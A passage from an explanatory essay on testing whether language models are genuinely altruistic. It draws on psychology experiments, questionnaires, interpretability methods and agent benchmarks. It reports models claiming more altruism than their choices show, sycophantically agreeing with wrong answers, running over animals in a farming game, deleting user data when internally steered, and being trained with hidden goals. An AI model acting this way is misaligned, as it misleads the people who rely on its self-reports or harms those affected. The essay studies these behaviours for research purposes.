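| GPT-4o-mini | 4.64 | 4.27 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.04 | 3.59 |
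| MistralNeMo | 3.97 | 3.13 |

MistralNeMo's scores are considerably lower in Arabic and Japanese. The model may care less about people who write to it in those languages, which a researcher could test by comparing how well it helps in each language. But it may also have learned how speakers of each language tend to answer, or understand the items less well in some languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which found similar shifts across six languages, therefore treats the questionnaire as a supplementary check and relies on models' decisions instead.

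Researchers can change the answers even more by giving a model a persona, a character to play. Costa and colleagues had each model answer as 100 different characters and calculated two quantities:

robustness = 1 / (average spread of a model's repeated answers as the same character)

susceptibility = average spread of its answers between characters

When they played the same character repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost identical answers, while Grok 4's answers varied about 30 times as much (robustness of 108 and 3.3). When the character changed, the two models' answers changed by about the same amount (susceptibility of 0.75 and 0.77). One character lowered the models' average care score from 4.11 to 2.91.

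Not every persona has such an effect. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had open models answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between countries on only 2 of the 36 items, compared with 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A persona that changes a model's answers need not change its behaviour as expected. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for prompts that made GPT-3 put as much weight as possible on one moral foundation, then asked whether it would donate to the charity Save the Children and, if so, how much, from $10 to $250. It gave 39% less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt. The model is now very old and each prompt had only 20 trials, so the size of the difference may not mean much. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a prompt which raises the care score will also make a model more generous.

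### Stated values, judgments and behaviour

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), the best-known early study of models' consistency, compared their answers to the MFQ with their judgments of the vignettes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave contradictory responses to the two, whereas people's responses are broadly coherent. Both models are long out of date.

"Hypocrite" was also too strong a word. Oliver and colleagues point out that some disagreement is to be expected, because approving of a principle in the abstract is different from judging a particular case. Neither instrument measures behavior. Batson's students were hypocrites because they wanted to look fair while keeping the better task, but a model that rates a stranger's cruelty has nothing to gain or lose.

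Later research has compared what models say about themselves with what they do. One objection to the older comparisons was that questionnaires written for people may not describe how models differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis of the answers produced five traits, including verbosity and guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests.

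Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user prompts. Three language models rated all 2,500 for the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The human and model ratings of the 25 models' behavior agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.51. But the 25 models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

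The result for guardedness is the most revealing because people's ratings of this trait were the most reliable. The models really did differ in guardedness, yet the correlation between these ratings and the models' self-descriptions was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with so few models even that could be due to chance.

None of the five traits is altruism, so Contreras's results don't rule out that models describe their own altruism accurately, but they do make it less likely. Contreras suggests that training may teach models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how careful they actually are, and developers have at least as much reason to want a model that describes itself as caring.

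Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, which is roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who uses one language model to judge whether another is as caring as it claims might therefore confirm a claim that people would reject.

### Does a human scale measure the same thing in a model?

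Psychologists who use a questionnaire in a new culture have to check that it still measures the same thing. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research on psychological testing of language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that questionnaires designed for people need the same check when they are given to models. One such check is whether answers that correlate in people also correlate in models. In several studies of personality and values they did not, which suggests that the items measure something different in models.

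Ye and colleagues describe other reasons to doubt models' answers to questionnaires. Some models agree with both a statement and its opposite, and some favour whichever option is labelled "A". In one study of political opinions, the answers were no better than random after the researchers corrected for the order of the options. Models also tend to give socially desirable answers, and they may have seen the questionnaires and their scoring keys during training.

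Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, found that large models trained to follow instructions gave reliable and valid answers to personality questionnaires, and that these answers could predict how the models did on a later task. But they got the necessary variety in answers by assigning each model many different characters. Their result shows that a model told to be agreeable can describe and play an agreeable character consistently. It is weaker evidence that the questionnaires measure what a model is like without an assigned character.

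### What 24 models claimed and chose

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, applied three measures to altruism itself, with 24 models from nine providers.

The first was a word-association task. Models sorted words from a list of 32 into "self-interest" and "other-interest". Half of the words were positive, such as "generous" and "caring", and half were negative, such as "greedy" and "callous". The score runs from −1 to 1:

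score = share of positive words sorted as other-interest + share of negative words sorted as self-interest − 1

All 24 models had positive scores, with an average of 0.87.

The second measure consisted of 17 dilemmas, each with a self-focused and an other-focused option. For example, the model had to advise a friend whether to keep $100 or donate all of it, whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move, and whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. In a pilot that included a third, balanced option, every model always chose it, so Andric removed it. With only two options, models chose the other-focused one 65.6% of the time on average.

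For the third measure, models rated their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One was that helping others is a guiding principle behind their responses. The average was 5.65, which Andric converted to a percentage:

(5.65 − 1) / 6 = 0.775, or 77.5%

Andric calls the difference between this figure and the 65.6% a "virtue signaling gap". Eighteen of the 24 models claimed over five points more altruism than they chose, but the models varied a great deal:

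| Model | Claimed altruism | Other-focused choices | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3% | 56.2% | +33 |
| Mistral Nemo | 78.5% | 47.9% | +31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 62.5% | −17 |
| Average of all 24 | 77.5% | 65.6% | +12 |

Neither the word scores (correlation 0.22) nor the self-ratings (correlation 0.36) significantly predicted the choices. The 95% interval for the self-ratings runs from −0.04 to 0.66, so we can't tell from this study whether models that rate themselves as more altruistic choose much more altruistically or no more so.

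### What the twelve points measure

Andric modelled the word task on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people sort words. Someone who sorts faster when "self" shares a key with the positive words may have an attitude they would not admit to. Models have no comparable reaction times, so Andric recorded where they put the words instead. But even a selfish person who knows English will sort "generous" under other-interest, and Andric accepts that the task measures explicit associations between meanings, not unconscious attitudes. The high scores therefore show that models know what the words mean, so it is unsurprising that they don't predict the models' choices.

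The dilemmas have a more serious problem. Andric had models advise a friend because they hedge less in that role, but the friend then makes the sacrifice and the model gives up nothing. A model that tells the friend to keep the $100 may be looking after the friend, yet the answer counts as selfish. The problem is even clearer with the drowning stranger, because untrained rescuers often drown and waiting for help may be better advice for everyone. Andric acknowledges that the models are recommending altruism to others, not choosing it for themselves. The 65.6% is therefore useful as a measure of how models weigh one person's interests against another's, but it doesn't show how they weigh their own interests.

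The two percentages are also on different scales. One is a position between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", and the other is a share of choices. A model doesn't contradict itself if it agrees that it usually encourages small favours but advises a friend not to give away all their money. A researcher could widen or close the gap just by picking harder or easier dilemmas. Suppose Andric had kept the balanced option and given it half a point. If all 24 models had chosen it every time, as the models in the pilot did, they would have scored 50%, and the gap would have grown from 12 points to 27.5 with no change in any model's opinion of itself.

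The self-ratings may be too high for a simple reason. Only three of the 15 statements are reversed, so that agreement counts against altruism. A model that strongly agreed with everything would get 7 points on twelve statements and 1 point on the other three:

(12 × 7 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 5.8, which converts to 80%

Blind agreement could produce a score slightly above the average claim. It can't explain the whole gap, because 13 models scored above 80% and so must have answered at least one reversed statement differently. But it could explain part of the gap, and a scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed statements would keep blind agreement from raising the score.

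The figures for single models are rough too. Andric counts a model as well calibrated if its claim is within five points of its choices, but with 17 dilemmas, one changed answer moves the figure for its choices by about six points. Most of the published rates also fit 48 trials, not the 51 Andric describes. For instance, 85.4% is 41 out of 48, and no whole number out of 51 gives it. One dilemma therefore seems to be missing from most models' results.

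The study does support the narrower conclusion that how a model rates its own altruism is a poor substitute for observing its choices. Llama 3.1 8B rated itself far below every other model but chose the other-focused option more often than Grok 4 Fast, which rated itself second highest. This comparison uses only the models' order on each scale, so it doesn't require converting one scale into the other.

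A researcher could measure the gap by describing the same 17 dilemmas to a model, asking in how many it would recommend the other-focused option, and then presenting them one at a time in new conversations. The predicted and actual shares would cover the same choices. Andric also recommends asking models to predict their own behaviour.

A researcher could also investigate a model's motives by asking it to predict what would make it stop helping, then testing the prediction. The model might predict that it would work just as hard for a user even if its grader preferred that it didn't, or that it would hand the user over to a better helper. If it behaves differently under those conditions, its account of its motives is wrong in at least that respect. If the prediction is correct, the evidence about motive comes from the behaviour, and the prediction shows only that the model can describe that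 behaviour.

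## Looking inside the brain and the model

Neither people nor models reliably describe their own motives, so researchers have also looked for motives in brain or network activity during a decision.

### Two reasons to give

In 2016, Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and colleagues at the University of Zurich gave people different motives for the same generous act, then tried to tell from brain scans who had which motive. Each of the 34 participants met two partners, who were working with the researchers. In the first group (18 people), the participant repeatedly watched one partner receive painful shocks, which tends to arouse empathy. In the second group (16 people), one partner gave up money several times to spare the participant a shock, so that the participant would want to return the kindness. The other partner in each group did neither and served as a baseline. Participants in both groups received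 the same number of shocks.

The participants then lay in a scanner and repeatedly chose between more money for themselves and more money for one of the partners. Both experiences made them more generous to the special partner than to the baseline partner by about the same amount, so an observer could not have told the groups apart by their choices.

The levels of activity in different brain regions did not separate the groups either. Hein's team therefore estimated how strongly the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum influenced one another during generous choices. They used dynamic causal modelling, which finds the strengths of influence that best explain the scans. It produced seven numbers for each person, four for connections between the regions and three for inputs from elsewhere. The team subtracted each person's values for the baseline partner, then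 trained a program on the other participants' results and used it to predict which group the person came from.

| What the program used | Correct guesses (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Increase in generous choices | 41% |
| Activity in the three regions | 55% |
| All seven connection and input values | 68% |
| The three most informative connections | 77% |

The most informative connection ran from the anterior insula to the ventral striatum. It was strongly positive when people returned a kindness and slightly negative when they had watched someone in pain. Among those returning a kindness, it was also stronger in people who liked their partner more.

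### The limits of reading a motive from a scan

With 34 people, a rough 95% interval for the 68% runs from 53% to 84%. The 77% is probably too high, because the team picked the best of seven versions after seeing how each one did. Behaviour was also more informative than the table shows. When the program also had data on how generous each person was to the baseline partner, it classified 64% correctly using choices alone, though the same addition raised the figure for brain connections to 83%.

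The program learned to recognise an experience, which is not quite the same as a motive. Someone whose partner has spared them pain may like the partner and want them to do well, or may think they ought to repay the kindness, which would be a duty motive. The empathy group's motive is just as ambiguous in Batson's terms. Its members gave more the worse they felt while watching the shocks, but that feeling could be personal distress as easily as empathic concern. The experiment therefore distinguished two ways people come to give, and either could involve more than one ultimate goal.

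It is even riskier to use a scan to infer a motive that nobody induced. When participants gave to the baseline partner, their connections looked much like those of the empathy group. Some other motive might produce the same pattern, so the similarity doesn't establish that people ordinarily give out of empathy. A program that can assign only two labels will also give one of them to a person who gives to impress the experimenter.

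Other studies have linked connections between brain regions to altruism. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review, describes work by Weng and colleagues in which one such connection predicted how much more altruistic people became after compassion training. This helps explain how much people give, but not why. Hein's experiment is more useful for studying motives because its two groups behaved alike.

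### Splitting activations into features

Researchers can observe a language model far more closely than a brain, since they can record every activation, but the recording is hard to read. A network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It has a large dictionary of patterns, or features, and learns to rebuild the model's activations by adding up a few of them:

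activations ≈ (strength of feature 1 × pattern 1) + (strength of feature 2 × pattern 2) + ...

For any one text, nearly all the strengths are zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". Because it can use only a few features at a time, it does best if each one captures something that recurs in many texts. Researchers guess what a feature means from the texts that activate it or the words it makes the model more likely to write.

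These guesses are uncertain, because a feature with a convincing label may not be a unit that the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts were fixed at random. The partly random versions scored slightly lower on feature interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly higher on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

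### From one word to 2,048 features

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Shuhuai Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the causes of giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The model played the dictator game with $100, and the prompt described it as a "generous" decision maker, a "selfish" one or just a decision maker. The researchers calculated the average gift from the probabilities the model assigned to different amounts.

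| Description in the prompt | Average share given |
|---|---|
| Generous | 49.1% |
| No adjective | 46.4% |
| Selfish | 22.1% |

The word "generous" raised giving by only 2.7 points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. About nine-tenths of the gap between the two personas therefore comes from telling the model to be selfish, so the features that separate them, though labeled altruism, may mainly reflect selfishness.

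To find those features, the researchers subtracted the activations under "selfish" from the activations under "generous" and measured how closely each feature's pattern matched the difference. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, changing the sum of money, the task's wording or the adjectives (for example, to "prosocial" and "egoistic"). They then selected the 2,048 strongest features among those that stood out in every version and always pointed in the same direction. These make up 0.024% of the features in the autoencoder's dictionaries and cluster around layer 20 of the model's 32.

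The researchers next found that some of the features were relatively more active on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, and others on tasks that take several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic problems. They labelled 327 of the first group "System 1" and 328 of the second "System 2", after psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They use the labels only to summarise when the features are active and do not claim that the model thinks in these two ways.

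### Changing the features

A feature can differ between the two prompts without affecting the gift. To test which features affect it, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while setting chosen features to the strengths they had under the other. Under the "generous" prompt, giving the System 2 features their "selfish" strengths reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. The reduction was 1.0 point for the System 1 features and 0.6 points for an equally large random sample of unlabelled features. Patching in the opposite direction increased the gift under the "selfish" prompt.

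The System 2 features had a large effect, but some of them may simply help the model produce numbers. The model had to answer with a number, and one of the three reasoning tasks used to label these features consisted of arithmetic problems. The large effect therefore may not mean that generosity takes deliberation.

The researchers also combined the labelled features into a steering vector, which they could add to the activations when the prompt had no adjective:

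steering vector = sum over features of (strength under "generous" − strength under "selfish") × the feature's pattern

Adding the vector moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. It also worked in games that weren't used to construct it. In the trust game, an investor decides how much to send to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it. Playing as the investor, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when the vector was added and 2.8% when it was subtracted.

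As a check, the researchers steered the model while it answered three puzzles with numerical answers, such as how long lily pads take to cover half a lake. The answers hardly changed, so the vector doesn't push all numbers up or down. However, each puzzle has one right answer, which may have kept the model's answers from changing. A stricter check would be to ask the model for a number that is a matter of choice but affects nobody, such as how to divide 100 litres of paint between two walls. If the vector pushes that answer towards 50 as well, it has more to do with equal division than with other people.

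### Strategy and sentiment

The researchers also sorted features by the ten words each promoted most strongly. "Strategy" features promote words about self-interest, such as "zero" and "keep", or fairness, such as "split" and "equal". "Sentiment" features promote words such as "sad", "hate" and "fun". Patching the strategy features changed the gifts substantially, but patching the sentiment features had little effect.

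The fairness list includes "50", "40", "60" and "half", and the self-interest list includes "0", so some strategy features directly promote possible answers to the question, and it is not surprising that changing them changes the answer. A feature also counted as strategy if just one of its ten words was on a strategy list, even when others were on a sentiment list. The word lists therefore don't support reading this result as evidence that the model gives on principle and not out of feeling.

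The sentiment lists are a poor measure of empathic concern. They contain "guilt", "worry" and "love" but not "sympathy", "compassion" or "tender". The recipient also has no obvious need, as in the Cologne dictator game. Other work has shown that emotion representations in Claude can have large effects on its behaviour in more dramatic situations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the many features for negative sentiment may relate to avoiding guilt. But if patching the sentiment features barely changes the gifts, guilt is not a promising explanation for the gifts.

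### A cause of giving is not yet a motive

The patching results are good evidence that these features help to cause the model's gifts, even if the features are mislabeled. The gifts alone couldn't show this. But the "generous" and "selfish" prompts differ in how much the model gives, and "generous" doesn't specify why. A model might give because it cares about the recipient, because it applies a rule of equal shares, or because it is acting out the word. Any of these would produce a difference between the two prompts.

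The other games give some hints. In the ultimatum game, steering towards generosity raised the smallest offer the model would accept. Concern for the other player should if anything lower it, because a rejection leaves both players with nothing. A rule of equal shares or a simple pull towards 50 explains the rise better. In the trust game, sending more isn't necessarily kind, since an investor who expects a good return may do it out of self-interest.

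The researchers also had versions of the dictator game in which each dollar given became 25 cents or four dollars. These could separate explanations further. If *x* is the amount given, equal payoffs require:

each dollar becomes 25 cents: 100 − x = 0.25x, so x = 80

each dollar becomes four dollars: 100 − x = 4x, so x = 20

A model whose goal is to do as much good as possible with the money should instead give more when the gift grows. A model that has only learned that half is a good answer should give 50 in both versions. Steering increased the gifts in both versions, but all three explanations are consistent with an increase, so only the amounts could distinguish them.

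Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector without an autoencoder. They had another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, answer 50 moral dilemmas after instructions to be altruistic or not, and took the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of instruction. Steering with this vector raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. Giving away more than half the money is hard to explain by a rule of equal shares, but we would expect it from a model acting out the word "altruistic".

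Their other results are also evidence against the idea that the vector simply raises or lowers the model's concern for others. Strong steering away from altruism made the model offer more in two of the games. In a game about making amends, steering tripled a rating of how altruistic the answers sounded but raised the payments by only 50%. Steering with a similar vector for forgiveness made the model's language more forgiving but its choices in several games less forgiving.

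Even a steering vector that works perfectly may not reveal how the model normally decides, because it can change the model's answer without recreating a state that the model reaches by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) draws this distinction.

### When the same answer has different causes

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is closer to Hein's design. A model may agree with a user because the user is right or to please the user, and the words can be identical. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used questions the model could answer correctly, such as 18 − 12, and had the user suggest either the right number or a wrong one. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the patterns for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same (a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical).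 By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Adding the pattern for sycophantic agreement made the model agree with wrong answers and left its agreement with right ones largely unchanged.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, got a less encouraging result with Llama-3-8B. The activations for sycophantic agreement and agreement with established facts also differed in this model, but a vector meant to reduce sycophancy reduced both. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, and agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%.

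The contrast used to compute each vector may explain much of the difference. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a separate vector for each kind of agreement, while Buchan subtracted agreement in general from disagreement in general. Subtracting "selfish" from "generous" is like Buchan's contrast because it groups all reasons for giving together. A researcher who wants to separate concern from fairness has to subtract one from the other.

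Agreement is an easier case than generosity, however, because the two kinds of agreement differ in whether the user is right, and the patterns may partly reflect that difference. With generosity, two models could be given the same facts and still give $50 for different reasons.

### Motives in stories about other people

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, come closest to the missing contrast. They wrote 70 short accounts of everyday events, such as someone reporting a problem to a coach or a landlord, and gave each one four endings that differed only in whether the person acted out of duty, out of concern for others, for their own benefit, or to harm someone. Readers agreed with the intended motive 98% of the time.

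The researchers ran the accounts through Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and trained a linear probe for each motive. A probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations that predicts a label, here whether the text states that motive. In the layers that Wu and Shi used, the probes could recognise the motives in events they had not been trained on. So the model represents duty and concern differently, at least when a text states them explicitly.

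They then applied the probes to a story about Dr Bauer, a physician who reports a colleague's fraudulent bills. They compared each probe's reading with the model's own rating of the motive, on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state an opposing one. These are the results when Dr Bauer reports the fraud within the clinic:

| Motive | Probe's reading | Model's rating |
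|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Own benefit | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Harming the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The model's output attributed much more concern to Dr Bauer than the probe detected. This gap is another reason not to rely on a model's statements about motives, although the probe may miss some of what the model represents.

Steering separated the motives less cleanly than reading did. When Wu and Shi reduced the model's rating of concern to the average human rating, its rating of duty hardly changed. But when they reduced its rating of duty to the human average, its rating of concern fell to 0.81 points below the human average on a six-point scale. One steering vector contrasted duty with the wish to harm and the other contrasted concern with self-interest, so neither contrasted concern with duty directly.

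The larger gap is between understanding a motive and having it. A novelist can describe a miser's greed in detail without being greedy, and Gemma's representation of Dr Bauer's duty may have no influence on what Gemma does when someone needs help. Sun and Zhang's results give some reason to doubt that it does, because their vectors for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expected of others were partly distinct.

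### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have combined Hein's matched behaviour with the tools for changing a model's activations. A researcher could write many dictator game prompts that each give the model one of three reasons to share: a wish for the other player to do well, a belief that equal shares are right, or the role of a generous character in a drama. They would adjust the prompts until all three kinds led to the same average gift, then calculate how each kind's activations differ from the others'. Because the average gifts match, these differences could not simply represent "give more" or "say 50".

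The next step is to strengthen each pattern under a neutral prompt, in situations that the original prompts never mentioned:

| Pattern strengthened | The other player needs $80 for medicine | The other player is rich | Any gift would cost the other player free medical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other player | Gives about $80 | Gives little | Gives nothing |
| A rule of equal shares | Gives $50 | Gives $50 | Gives $50 |
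| Playing a generous character | Gives a lot | Gives a lot | Gives a lot |

A principle of giving according to need would lead to the same gifts as concern, so it requires its own prompts and pattern. The waiting list for home nursing would be a good further test because it involves no gift or sum of money that the patterns could be tied to.

These tests follow the same idea as *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, in which Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that are present before a model acts, last while it acts and can lead to different actions in different settings. They found such states in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B for programming steps such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they moved the state from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same step in the new language, with different code. A pattern for concern should pass a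 similar test, leading to a gift in one situation and a refusal in another. But passing would not show that concern is an ultimate goal. The palindrome check was only a step in a task the prompt had set, and a model can also treat someone's welfare as a step towards approval.

Even if every prediction in the table came true, the patterns would only show what makes the model *act like* someone who cares. To learn why it ordinarily helps, the researcher would have to check whether the pattern for concern is active when the model isn't prompted to show concern, then suppress the pattern and see whether the help stops. If the help continues, the pattern may still have contributed, because a network can have a spare route to the same act, just as the student had two sufficient reasons to visit the nursing home. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that their model still performed well when they cut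 122 important components off from the task description, and failed much more often only when they cut off 250.

The researcher would also want to test the method on models whose motives are already known. Højmark and colleagues made such models by instructing a model to act on behalf of one party, keeping the runs in which it did so, and rewriting its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal. They then trained the model on the result. The same procedure could produce one model that helps out of concern and another that helps on principle.

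Success with such models might not carry over to ordinary ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give 61 small models unusual behaviours, then tested how easily interpretability tools could detect them. The results depended heavily on the training method, and behaviours mixed into a model's normal post-training were often harder to find than ones added afterwards. A motive that a model acquired during ordinary training may be harder still to find. A researcher should therefore plant each motive in several ways and check that the detection method finds it every time.

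## What every method assumes about its subject

Psychologists can take several things more or less for granted about a student in a laboratory, but none of them is certain for a language model. The women who watched Elaine in Batson's experiment had something to lose by taking her shocks. They could not have read about the experiment beforehand, because Batson's group had not yet published it. Each was one person whose character would persist after the experiment, and each presumably wanted something when she agreed or refused to take Elaine's place.

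### What a model loses by giving

A person who gives away ten dollars has ten dollars less. Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to create a comparable loss for four OpenAI models by paying them in tokens, the units of text that OpenAI charges for. The experimenters promised to buy 500 tokens' worth of a model's services if it kept 500 tokens.

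They first checked that the models preferred more tokens to fewer when nobody else was involved, since otherwise a gift might just be a random number. Some prompts asked how many tokens a model would accept and others how many it would refuse, so a model that always wrote the biggest number would get the second kind wrong. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took the maximum 92% of the time. The other three did so less than 20% of the time, so their gifts reveal little.

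In the dictator game, text-davinci-003's median gift was about a third of its tokens when the recipient was another AI model, 24% for a charity and 22% for the human experimenter. Johnson and Obradovich cautiously compare this to animals' favouring of their kin. But the experimenter promised to use the tokens given to the other model and to keep the cash value of those given to him. A model could show the same preference just because it expected tokens to pay for AI services.

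A bigger problem is that the tokens may be worth nothing to the model. When the experimenters buy tokens, OpenAI gets the money and the model gets more work. The initial check shows that the model could tell which number brought the larger payoff and usually wrote it, but it doesn't show that the model lost anything by writing a different one.

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors across a farm in a game to collect corn. When an animal blocked the way, the autopilot asked the model whether to drive over it, which took no extra fuel, or go round it, which usually took 2 units. Driving over a rock took 10 units, and every model avoided almost all the rocks, so they all responded to a stated fuel penalty. Some models also drove over more animals when going round took more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, drove over about 17% of animals when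 the detour took 1 unit and 38.7% when it took 8. But some models drove over animals even when the detour took no extra fuel, so saving fuel was not the only reason.

Giving up fuel is a better test of sacrifice than using tokens, but the sacrifice isn't clearly the model's own. The prompt set the task, and no tractor ever ran out of fuel. A model that used 2 units of fuel to spare a pig was like an employee who spends a little of the company's money on a kindness. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for other models when helping them meant giving up less. Something evidently competes with helping, but it may only be the model's assigned work. Cassel and colleagues also call the regard "apparent", because they can't easily tell what caused it.

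Something might be bad for a model itself if the model had an internal state that it acted to avoid. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for such a state in 25 open models by comparing activations on sentences about pain with those on controls, including sentences about fear, anger and ordinary bodily sensations. The activation pattern they found responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering, which makes it a promising basis for measuring what is bad for the model itself.

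Tagliabue and colleagues then strengthened the pattern in several Qwen 2.5 models and gave them buttons to press. The models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% normally. They pressed the buttons even when they got nothing in return, which we would not expect if they were seeking relief from something like pain. One model also chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one 94% of the time. The researchers conclude that the pattern disrupts the avoidance of harm more than it makes a model try to escape.

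*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that patterns other than pain can also drive harmful choices. In one set of 1,212 trials with the pain pattern, the model's answers about its state never named pain. So neither study gives researchers a sacrifice that they could use in a dictator game.

Altruism doesn't require sacrifice, so a model that loses nothing by helping could still be altruistic. But the dictator game is much less informative when the model has nothing to lose, because keeping the money isn't selfish and giving it away could come from concern, a rule, a role or a habit.

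### Models have read the experiments

A model's training data may include the original report of the Elaine experiment, later criticisms of it and textbooks that explain its purpose. Joshua May, a philosopher who criticised the merging argument, co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Nature* on how to test models' moral competence. One difficulty, according to his university's news site (UAB Reporter, 2026), is that models have already been trained on the standard moral test questions and experts' commentary on them. Ye and colleagues call this data contamination and warn that a model may reproduce a memorised pattern instead of revealing its own traits.

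It is harder to show that a particular answer came from memory. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) cites work in which models playing human participants in classic experiments gave unnaturally accurate answers. The models drew on knowledge that ordinary participants lack, but not necessarily on knowledge of the experiments.

A control question may not show whether a model has read a dilemma correctly. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes a test with the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. The researchers also asked the models how many people would die, to check whether they had misread the dilemma. But a model that had memorised the dilemma would also give the right number.

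A researcher can learn more by changing the story and keeping the conflict, or keeping the story and removing the conflict. The researcher could replace Sheri Summers, the dying girl on the waiting list, with a tenant waiting for a wheelchair ramp behind other tenants. The conflict is the same, but the model won't have read this version. Or the researcher could keep Sheri and add that a donor has just paid for every child to get help today, so moving her up delays nobody. A model that still refuses out of fairness to the other children is answering the famous version.

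Even then, a difference between a model's answers to the old story and a new one proves little, because models' answers can change for trivial reasons. May and his co-authors describe a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they were asked for a multiple-choice answer or a brief open one. The researcher therefore needs perhaps a dozen new stories, to see whether the answer to the famous story falls outside the normal range of answers to the new ones.

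### A thousand answers from one model

In the trolley study, the researchers sent each dilemma to each of two OpenAI models 1,000 times. Johnson and Obradovich collected 19,820 decisions in their dictator games, but from only four models. A thousand people differ in upbringing and temperament, whereas a thousand answers from one model to one prompt come from the same weights and differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. If the researcher turns the randomness off, all the answers should be the same.

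More answers do give a more precise estimate of what one model does with one prompt. They don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt. Suppose a model's average gift varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and its answers to any one wording vary with a standard deviation of 10. For an estimate of its average gift across such wordings:

standard error = √(15² / number of wordings + 10² / total number of answers)

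one wording, 1,000 answers: √(225 + 0.1) ≈ 15 points

20 wordings, 50 answers each: √(11.25 + 0.1) ≈ 3.4 points

Both designs use 1,000 answers, but the second is more than four times as precise.

For a claim about models in general, the number of models matters most. All nine models in HarvestBench drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. If each were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all nine agreeing would be:

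2 × (1/2)⁹ ≈ 0.4%

But four of the nine came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and models from one developer probably share data and training methods. Counting each of the five developers once gives a much less impressive figure:

2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6%

### Weights, prompt or persona

Even with a single model, it can be unclear who is helping. Brazilek and colleagues used two system prompts. One told the model it would score points for deliveries, teamwork and morality, but did not define morality. The other left morality out. Neither gave any instructions about animals.

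| Model | Animals driven over when morality counted | Animals driven over when the prompt left morality out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra appears merciful in the middle column and ruthless in the last. Neither description is right if the subject is the trained weights, because their disposition to spare animals depends on whether the prompt makes morality count. If the system prompt explains the mercy, the concern may belong to whoever wrote the prompt. But the prompt didn't say that morality covers animals, so that part came from the model.

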